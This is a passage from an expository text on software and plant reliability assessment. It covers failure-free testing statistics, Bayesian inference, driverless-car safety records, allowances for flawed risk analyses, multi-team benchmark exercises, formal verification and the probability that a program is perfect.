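Littlewood and Wright instead use the whole test record, including the demands and failures before a repair. The system needs 6,635 demands in total if it fails once, and 18,778 if it fails nine times. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system must handle 5,635 more without failing, which is more than the original test required. If it comes on demand 4,602, another 2,033 are enough. Their rule assumes that the repair neither makes the system more reliable nor introduces a worse fault.

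### Predicting the future from a clean record

After a system passes a test, someone may be 99% confident that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. As Littlewood and Wright point out, that person still accepts a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly much higher. A plant manager therefore can't tell from the confidence level how likely the system is to get through the next year.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate λ (the prior) and updates it with the test results. To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they give every value of λ equal weight. After a time t₀ without failure, the weight of each value becomes proportional to e^(−λt₀), the chance of such a clean record at that rate. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t over these weights gives

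P(no failure in a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another year, and a 10% chance of running for nine more. To be 99% sure that it will get through the next year, the observer would need to have seen it run for 99 years without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is unrealistic, since most observers know something about a system before they test it. So they also work out what an observer would have to believe in advance to reach a stronger conclusion. In one of their examples, a system has passed a 1,000-hour test, and the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, the observer must have given it a 46% chance of running that long before the test. The test raises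 this to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

That belief could come from the developer's record on earlier projects. If all n of them met their targets, and the observer knows nothing else, the next project has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target. After ten successes, the next project still has an 8% chance of missing its target. Few developers have ten earlier systems whose reliability anyone has measured to the required level.

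### Targets that testing cannot reach

Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours.

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,140,000 years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

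By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system's mean time between failures exceeds a target takes a failure-free test about three times as long as that target. Testing extra copies of a program helps only if they receive different inputs, because identical programs given the same inputs repeat the same test.

Such requirements can be reasonable. According to Littlewood and Strigini, at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has several critical systems. A fleet can therefore need more reliability than anyone can demonstrate before the aircraft fly.

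Regulators had responded in different ways by the time Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993. The guidance for aircraft software prescribed good development practice but set no numerical limit on errors, because no available method could give enough confidence that a program met one. Guidelines for British nuclear plants told analysts never to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, so designers had to provide other protection. The nuclear rule is easier to defend, since testers can often run 30,000 simulated demands.

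### Finding and fixing faults

Software usually becomes more reliable during testing as programmers find and remove faults, which engineers call reliability growth. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the times between failures and extrapolate it. They can work well for modest reliability targets, but further testing brings diminishing improvements. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a military command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

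Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the faults that remain tend to cause failures rarely. In data on large IBM systems that E. N. Adams published in 1984, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A fault that causes one failure every 5,000 years on average would cause more than 20 times as many failures as a limit of one failure per billion hours allows. A thousand such faults would together cause a failure every five years on average, yet removing one would lower the failure rate by only 0.1%.

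Butler and Finelli tested how far a growth model could help, using data from an experiment with six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. They extrapolated this trend to the point where the program, handling ten inputs a second, would have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. Programmers would have to remove 23 faults to get there, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

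These figures are a best case for the model because they assume that the trend continues perfectly. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems with a long history of repairs, a further fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

### Testing with the wrong inputs

All these calculations assume that the test has the same operational profile as real use. Suppose a protection program handles 3,000 simulated demands without failing, but the test leaves out rapid temperature rises. These make up 1% of real demands, and the program fails on every one. The test seems to support a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, but the true figure is at least 1 in 100. Running more tests without rapid temperature rises would increase confidence in the wrong figure.

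The weekly pump tests could mislead in the same way if technicians ran them while the plant was cool, because even 27,000 such tests might never trigger the restart lockout.

Ladkin and Littlewood argue that inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the test, because a very small difference can matter. Some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs puts it into maintenance mode. Its operating records will probably contain no examples of this, because the developer regards maintenance as separate from operation. If a new customer's equipment happens to send that combination, the software will fail despite its clean record.

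For a system that handles each demand separately, this requirement is stricter than necessary. If at most 1 in 10,000 future demands is of a kind the test did not include, those demands can add at most 1 in 10,000 to the failure probability. But this limit does not apply to the maintenance mode, since one unusual input can affect every demand that follows.

The environment can also affect software in ways its developers don't expect. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developers had tried to make it independent of GPS and had assured assessors that it was. The assessors turned on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

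### Claims that software is "proven in use"

Companies that want to reuse software often present its past service as a test it has passed. In a typical case from Ladkin and Littlewood, a company has records of about 100 million hours in which an operating system performed a particular function without failure. The company wants to use the system where the standard IEC 61508 requires fewer than one failure in 10 million hours. Under the rule of three, 30 million failure-free hours would be enough, so the company seems to have more than three times the evidence it needs.

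Ladkin and Littlewood object that each trial of an operating system is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, including every input and its timing. Such a sequence will almost certainly never recur, and they can't see how anyone could show that future runs will match past ones. This objection goes too far, because two samples can come from the same distribution without sharing any members, just as two opinion polls can both be accurate without questioning the same people. But a change of use can matter a great deal, as it did for Ariane 5's software and the cells in the Boeing 787's battery. The company must therefore explain why the new use will resemble the old one, rather than just count hours.

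Their other conditions are also hard to meet. The records must include every failure, and one run must not affect the next. Ladkin and Littlewood relay an account that the widely used Linux operating system leaves part of the computer's memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers. Data left over from one run can therefore affect the next.

### Testing faster than real time

Computers can often run tests much faster than demands arise in real life, which helps most with systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli assume 0.1 seconds per test and the same target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. A system with ten inputs a second would still need more than a million years of testing, but one with an input a day would need 1.3 years, and one with an input a month only 16 days. In practice, systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process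 each one, and someone must check whether every answer is correct.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated setup that ran and checked 320 test cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, one core would take four hours to complete the 4.6 million successful tests needed for 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below one in a million.

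Testers can sometimes run a small program on every possible input. Ashmore's example takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings, which have about 134 million combinations. At the same speed, 32 cores could test them all in under four hours. A complete test doesn't depend on the operational profile, though it can't reveal a mistaken requirement. The method quickly becomes impractical as the input gets larger. With a single 64-bit number as input, the same 32 cores would need about 57 million years.

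In the pump example, engineers could run one simulated demand a second on the software that sends the start signal. At that speed, the 300,000 demands needed to check its failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take three and a half days. However, engineers can't start real pumps every second, and a one-second demand would end long before the restart lockout could develop.

Roltsch (2025), in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, gives an example of automated scripts that process 5,000 hours' worth of transactions in 25 hours. Roltsch advises against relying on such a test alone, because some faults appear only under heavy load. Healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, crashed on its first day in October 2013 with a few thousand users.

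Other faults depend on how long a system has been running. In February 1991, an American Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an incoming missile, which killed 28 soldiers. A programming error made the battery's tracking less accurate the longer it ran, and it had been running for more than 100 hours. A 25-hour test might have missed the problem, no matter how many simulated missiles it included.

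### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini's one-half result is pessimistic partly because it assumes no prior knowledge. Engineers know something about a design before they test it, but they can seldom justify a probability for every possible failure rate. With conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a system has met its design goal, and calculate with the most pessimistic prior that fits those beliefs. This method is the best available reply to the claim that failure-free testing can't support a demanding target, because it combines testing with other evidence without adding hidden optimistic assumptions.

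*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a self-driving car. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims to make its car 100 times safer than human drivers, and before any road testing an assessor is 90% confident that it has succeeded. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

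If the car drives without a death, the most pessimistic prior puts the 90% exactly at the design goal and the other 10% just above the human death rate. A car only slightly worse than a human driver is the hardest kind of unsafe car to rule out with a clean record. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 2.11. Over n miles without a death, the odds grow by a factor of e^((p − ε)n), where p is the human rate and ε is the design goal. The required distance is therefore

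n = ln(2.11) / (p − ε) ≈ 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

The rule of three would require 275 million miles, the figure the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published in 2016. The table gives results for other prior beliefs, and its 50% case is calculated from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
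| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

The method reduces the testing needed only if the assessor is already confident, and in the first case the driving raises confidence only from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial 90% confidence could come from a simple backup safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, together with the record of similar systems. This evidence would have to support a design goal 100 times better than the assessor's final claim, which is a lot to ask of it.

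A single death would greatly weaken the conclusion. With the same 90% belief, the formula's requirement rises from 69 million miles with no deaths to about 1.6 billion with one. It rises this much because the most pessimistic prior now assigns the 90% to the car being almost perfect, and even one death would be extremely unlikely with such a car. The classical requirement rises much less, from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

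Changes to the car also affect how much testing it needs. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles without a death when the company updates its software. It must then drive about 19 million more miles if the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, or 170 million more if the assessor is only 80% confident.

The method also depends on the quality of its data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should. If the records count failures without distinguishing these two types, even a calculation meant to be cautious can be dangerously optimistic.

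### The record of driverless taxis

Driverless cars have now driven far enough that these calculations can be applied to real data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to RAND's 275 million. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the human death rate is about one death in 3.7 million hours, a target hundreds of times less demanding than one failure in a billion hours.

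Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is about 3 crashes instead of 58. With a count of three, the true average could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85% if the human benchmark is right. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

Some independent evidence supports an improvement. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million Waymo miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

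The human benchmarks come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects for this when it compares all injury crashes, but not when it compares serious ones. If police reports omit some serious crashes, its figures for those crashes understate its advantage. Waymo also adjusts the benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

These results don't show how many deaths the cars prevent, because Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. The table gives the highest death rate compatible with each possible record, at 95% confidence.

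| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Highest compatible rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |

Even with no deaths, the limit would be slightly above the national rate for human drivers, 1.09, so the mileage alone can't show with 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026).

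Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths on these streets than human drivers do, but the fall in serious crashes is indirect evidence, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Deaths would also fall by about 95% if the same share of serious crashes were fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, but Waymo has a different mix of crash types. Among crashes that set off an airbag, those with another vehicle at an intersection were 95% less frequent than for human drivers, while front-to-rear crashes were only 41% less frequent.

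Driving the complete car also tests more than its software. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes up to mid-2025. The one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

The fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, it would pass 435 million miles, the classical requirement if there has been one death, in the first half of 2027. But the cars and roads are changing. In mid-2026, Waymo announced plans for driverless operation in four more cities, began testing its system on a new vehicle, and said it would soon test fully driverless cars on freeways in Dallas. The existing record provides little evidence about freeway driving, where higher speeds could make a rare failure more deadly.

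## Allowing for mistakes in the analysis

When a reliability target is too demanding to confirm by testing, engineers have to rely on analysis, which may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Each correction to the pump example dealt with a particular mistake, such as leaving out the intake. A reviewer who has checked for all of these still can't be certain that the analysis is right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to include this doubt in the estimate.

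### Two ways for a failure to happen

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, this is the probability if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first product is the report's figure, reduced slightly because the argument may be unsound. The second is the probability that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second product is then one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a much more likely explanation than bad luck.

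The second term matters only when the first is very small. If the report had given a probability of 10%, adding one in a million would have made no practical difference.

In the pump example, the original estimate was 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000. Suppose that the analysis has a 5% chance of being unsound, and that cooling would fail on 1 demand in 100 if it is. The second figure is what the system would achieve if the backup pump added no protection at all. The total is

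P(loss of cooling) ≈ (0.95 × 0.00011) + (0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0006

That is about 1 in 1,650, or five and a half times the original estimate, and 83% of it comes from the second term.

The uncertainty range calculated earlier for the pumps reflects only parameter uncertainty. Even comparing several plausible models would not account for a mistake the analysts haven't noticed, or an error in the science behind all the models. Ord and colleagues therefore ask separately whether an argument's background theory is adequate, whether its model is adequate, and whether its calculations are correct. The argument is sound only if all three are true.

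An analysis can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations, and there are historical examples of each. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, so his theory was inadequate. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the physics but left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in September 1999, shortly before it lost Mars Polar Lander. One program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

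### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which smash particles together at almost the speed of light. Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Others worried about "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

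An analysis for an earlier American collider had used this kind of argument to put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

The argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. When they corrected for this, they still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate term for the probability of disaster given that the argument is unsound.

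For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues started from a level of risk that people might accept. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths means that the probability of the safety argument being flawed and disaster occurring must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought no one had justified a figure that low, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

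This conclusion seems too strong. Even if the safety argument were flawed, black holes would still have to form at the collider's energies, fail to evaporate, contrary to theory, and grow quickly enough to matter. A physicist could reasonably put the probability of all that well below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues could answer that this argument could also be wrong, but they accept that further arguments help if they are independent.

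Giddings and Mangano built their 2008 safety analysis this way, with three arguments that would all have to fail before there was a danger. They argued first that black holes would evaporate, and second that any that didn't would keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous ones. Third, even if both of those arguments failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

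*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, though he and Giddings did not publish a probability. The spoken figure almost certainly leaves out the chance of a mistake. Even if three independent arguments each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, the probability that all three were wrong would be 10⁻²⁷, far higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

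### Where the two new numbers come from

The formula replaces one doubtful number with three, so it is useful only if an analyst has some basis for the two new ones.

To estimate the chance that an argument is unsound, Ord and colleagues start with retractions of scientific papers. Journals of medicine and biology retract about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggests that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, although they know that lives depend on it. Audits have found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use.

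Ord and colleagues take about 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake in one simple calculation. At that rate, a fault tree that needs 100 calculations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake. Many such mistakes would be harmless.

Reviewers do not reliably catch serious mistakes. Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, describes the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two babies had died. An expert witness put the probability of two cot deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million. This figure came from squaring the probability of one death, although siblings may share a hereditary cause. It was also the probability of two deaths if the mother was innocent, which is very different from the probability that she was innocent. Miller puts the odds, given two deaths, at 15 to 1 in favor of innocence. Clark was convicted of murder,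 and eighteen months later the appeal judges still called the figure "a straight mathematical calculation". She spent three years in prison before her lawyers got the verdict overturned.

The other new number, the probability of failure if the analysis is unsound, is harder to estimate. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests using the prior, which is what one would have believed without the analysis. Its example is a computer model that gives a politician a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. If the model has a bug, it provides no information, and the politician's chance returns to 50%, or to about 90% if incumbents usually win.

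An analysis with a 1% chance of being unsound can therefore lower the probability of a failure by at most a factor of 100 from the prior, however small the number it produces. For a 5% chance, the limit is a factor of 20. If the prior for the pumps is 1 in 100, no single analysis with a 5% chance of being unsound can support a failure probability below 1 in 2,000.

#### When the prior is already low

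The post also gives a case where the correction makes no difference. Bob enters a lottery with a billion players, so his chance of winning is one in a billion. Someone may have rigged the lottery, which would make the usual reasoning unsound. But we have no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance is still one in a billion. The second term is then smaller than the first.

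How much a possible mistake in the analysis raises the estimated risk depends on how often similar systems have failed. Rockets have historically failed on about 1 launch in 11. Suppose an analysis puts a new rocket's risk of failure at 1 in 100,000 but has a 10% chance of being unsound. If the risk is 1 in 11 when the analysis is unsound, the total risk is about 1 in 110. A possible mistake matters less for an ordinary office building. Such buildings rarely collapse, and an error in one engineer's calculation would seldom bring one down, because the design rules include safety factors.

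A reviewer of the pump example would therefore look for records of other plants with two-pump cooling systems. Without those records, the result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Chance that the analysis is unsound | Cooling fails 1 time in 1,000 if it is | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 8,400 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 900 |
| 5% | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 1,650 | 1 in 200 |
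| 20% | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 50 |

The correction shrinks as analysts find and fix mistakes. With the blocked intake and shared pump failures included, the estimate was 0.0016. Adding the same allowance for undiscovered mistakes raises it to 0.0020, an increase of only about a quarter. Keeping the full 5% may be too cautious, since some of it covered mistakes the analysts have since fixed.

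#### Whether mistakes could cancel out

A mistake might also have made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is close to zero, almost every other possible value is higher. In the pump example, suppose an unsound analysis is equally likely to give an estimate ten times too low or ten times too high. The true probability is then either 0.0011 or 0.000011, and the average of the two is about five times the original estimate.

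The same reasoning works in reverse for very pessimistic estimates. NASA's early estimate of Apollo's chance of success was less than 5%. The true chance could not have been much lower, so a reader who doubted the analysis should have raised the estimate.

Ord and colleagues concede that their own argument may be wrong. If there were a 90% chance that people should take the report's one-in-a-billion figure at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure was one in a million, the average would be about one in ten million, which is still 100 times the report's figure.

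A second analysis can reduce the allowance. If two teams' analyses each have a 5% chance of being unsound and their mistakes are independent, both are unsound 0.25% of the time, and the pump total falls from 1 in 1,650 to about 1 in 7,400. But mistakes, like pump failures, can have a common cause. If half of each team's chance of error comes from something they share, such as a textbook or a wrong drawing, the total is about 1 in 2,800.

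### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Better evidence on how often risk analyses go wrong comes from exercises in which several teams assess the same plant. In the European Union's ASSURANCE project (1998–2001), seven experienced teams analyzed a real ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results. The teams visited the plant together, received the same documents and shared the answers to their questions. Six teams calculated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. The seventh counted only how many independent things would have to go wrong for each accident to happen.

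One team estimated that a break between a delivery truck and its unloading arm would happen about once in 270 years, while another estimated about once in 6.7 million years. Some of the differences had simple causes. The teams had assumed different lengths of pipe, and some had ignored that certain pipes were in use for only part of the year. They had also used different databases of failure rates, or taken different numbers from the same one.

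The organizers then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams calculated again. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the accidents.

| Accident | First round | After aligning assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Major leak from the feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Rupture of a pressurized tank | 26 | 33 |
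| Break at the ship's unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |
| Break at the truck's unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Median of all eleven accidents | 150 | 44 |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as roughly one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. This understates the spread, because three other accidents still had ratios above 200, and the disagreement about the truck's tank had become much worse. The outlier for the unloading arm was the highest estimate, and it came from a team that had included accidental movements of the truck and badly connected flanges. The team had no data for these and had to guess, but its list of causes may have been the most complete.

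These results give a rough minimum for the chance that an analysis is unsound. If "unsound" means wrong by more than a factor of ten, at least 5 of the roughly 60 second-round estimates, or about 8%, would be unsound even if the true frequency of each accident were the one that made the most teams right. In the first round, the number was about twice as high. The 5% in the pump example is therefore optimistic. With 8%, the total would be about 1 in 1,100.

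The true share of unsound estimates could be much higher, because teams that agree may all be wrong. Miller argues that the industry's leak records consist mostly of small seepages from worn seals and gaskets, which have different causes from the large releases that kill people. If so, every team that relied on such records would have made the same mistake.

The teams agreed more closely on which accidents were most likely. In the second round, all six ranked the break at the ship's unloading arm first, although their estimates of its frequency differed by a factor of 615. Five ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last or second to last, and the sixth ranked it fourth. Such an analysis can help an owner decide what to improve first, even when its total is unreliable.

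The teams also disagreed about consequences. For the rupture of one pressurized tank, their estimates of how far a dangerous concentration of ammonia would reach ranged from 570 to 3,800 meters. A town deciding where to allow houses would get very different answers depending on which team it hired.

#### The earlier exercises at Ispra

The European Commission's research center at Ispra, Italy, had organized similar exercises for nuclear plants in the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four, on the reliability of systems, common-cause failures, human reliability, and sequences of events in an accident. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes the second, in which ten teams analyzed the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took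 part in the exercise on human reliability, according to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988).

Lauridsen and colleagues report that in an early exercise on system reliability, each team's uncertainty range was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. Individual experts are often overconfident in the same way. An owner who hires one team sees only that team's range, so a narrow range is not a good reason to lower one's estimate of the chance that the analysis is unsound.

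### Reviews of risk assessments

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, argue against relying on the total from a quantitative risk assessment, and the benchmark exercises are central to their case. They report that teams' results commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude, and by as much as six. A method can't be accurate if competent people who apply it to the same plant get such different answers. Rae and colleagues found no studies that contradicted this.

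Rae and colleagues still think risk assessment probably helps people design safer systems, though they found no controlled comparison with cheaper methods. Miller would replace the numbers with a written argument for why the plant is safe. That would avoid false precision, but Rae and colleagues expect many of the flaws in quantitative assessments to be equally common in assessments without numbers.

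To help reviewers, they collected the flaws described in research papers and in published reviews of real assessments, and sorted them by how much damage they do. At the lowest level, the report is too incomplete for anyone to reconstruct what the analysts did. At the next, flaws outweigh whatever information the analysis contains. Examples are leaving out software or human actions, assuming the system's designed behavior is safe, and getting a result that exactly meets the target. At the third level, flaws distort the result but probably don't dominate it, as when analysts average data inappropriately or wrongly assume independence.

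A reviewer could use these levels to choose the chance that an analysis is unsound. For a report at the lowest level, 5% would be far too low. Rae and colleagues call their scheme a hypothesis that still needs evaluation, so it can't supply an exact percentage. In the pump example, the assumption that the pumps fail independently would count as a third-level flaw, yet treating 10% of failures as shared made the estimate ten times higher. How much a flaw changes the estimate depends on the system as well as on the type of flaw.

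### What a proof about a program guarantees

Mathematical proof is the strongest form of analysis. In formal verification, engineers state in precise logical terms what a program must do and prove that it does so for every possible input. Testing can cover every input only for the smallest programs. A second program, called a proof checker, checks each step of the proof.

If the proof is sound and its assumptions hold, the probability that the program violates its specification is zero, so all the remaining risk is in the second term of the formula. The proof checker makes a calculation error very unlikely, so most of the doubt concerns the model and the specification. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, point out that a proof is about an abstract object and does not establish that a physical computer running the program will do what its users need.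 For example, a proof would not have saved Mars Polar Lander, because its landing software met a specification that was wrong.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for such problems in three verified systems that coordinate data across several machines. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), reports 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disks and the operating system. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The proofs relied on all of these being correct. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had verified.

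Tests of the compiler CompCert had similar results. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert's developers proved that its main translation steps preserve the program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues fed randomly generated programs to many compilers and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. In CompCert, they found wrong translations caused by the front end, which the developers had not yet verified, and a description of one processor that omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. But they found none of the middle-stage errors that they found in every other compiler they tested. After the developers had fixed the front end and verified more of it, the researchers found no wrong translations in about six years of processor time.

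Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

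These proofs cover particular security properties, which are only a small part of what a user might want from a library. A program that never crashes, for example, can still give a wrong answer. One proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error, provided that they do one thing at a time and their input stays below a set size. A reviewer should therefore compare a proof's conditions with the intended use.

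### The probability that a program is perfect

A proof or a very careful check can support a different kind of claim from a failure rate. Bertolino and Strigini define the probability of perfection as the probability that a program contains no faults at all, or none of a dangerous kind. If the program is perfect, it never fails from a design fault, however long people use it. If it is faulty, it fails on each demand with some probability θ. The chance that it gets through T demands without failing is therefore

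P(no failure in T demands) = P(perfect) + (1 − P(perfect)) × (1 − θ)^T

This has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula. The chance of a fault corresponds to the chance that the argument is unsound, and θ corresponds to the probability of failure if the argument is unsound.

Over long periods of use, a moderate probability of perfection can be worth more than a very low failure rate. The table shows the chance that a program runs for its whole service life without failing, if an assessor knows only its failure rate.

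| Use | Demands | At 1 failure in 10 million | At 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection, 30 years | 60 | 99.9994% | almost 100% |
| One type of airliner, 400 aircraft for 30 years | 3.6 million flights | 70% | 99.6% |
| One type of car, 1 million sold | 3 billion trips | almost 0% | 5% |

If the assessor is instead justifiably 90% confident that the program is perfect, the chance is at least 90% in every row. Engineers can simply test the reactor's program, but no feasible test could support such a claim for the car's, so evidence of perfection is the only realistic option there.

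Justifying the 90% is difficult. Bertolino and Strigini consider that figure plausible for a program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a limit, or where a formal proof rules out one specific kind of failure. Even then, the number should come from a record of how often similar programs, checked in the same way, turned out to have faults. They found that almost nobody was collecting such records.

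They also recommend testing a program that is probably perfect, in case it isn't. The first shuttle software contained a fault that had more than a 1 in 100 chance of upsetting the computers' synchronization at start-up. The fault in Ariane 5's software was certain to destroy the rocket, and one realistic test would have exposed it.

#### Backups that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby use the probability of perfection to solve part of the problem of shared software failures. Their paper *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012) considers a safety system with two channels, either of which can shut a plant down. Channel A is complex and certainly has some faults. Channel B is simple enough that it may have none. The system can fail only if A fails on a demand and B is imperfect, so

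P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

The probability that A fails on a demand can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, because whether B contains a fault was settled when its designers finished it and does not depend on which demand arrives. Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities would be wrong, since a demand that is difficult for A may also be difficult for B. If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the whole system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

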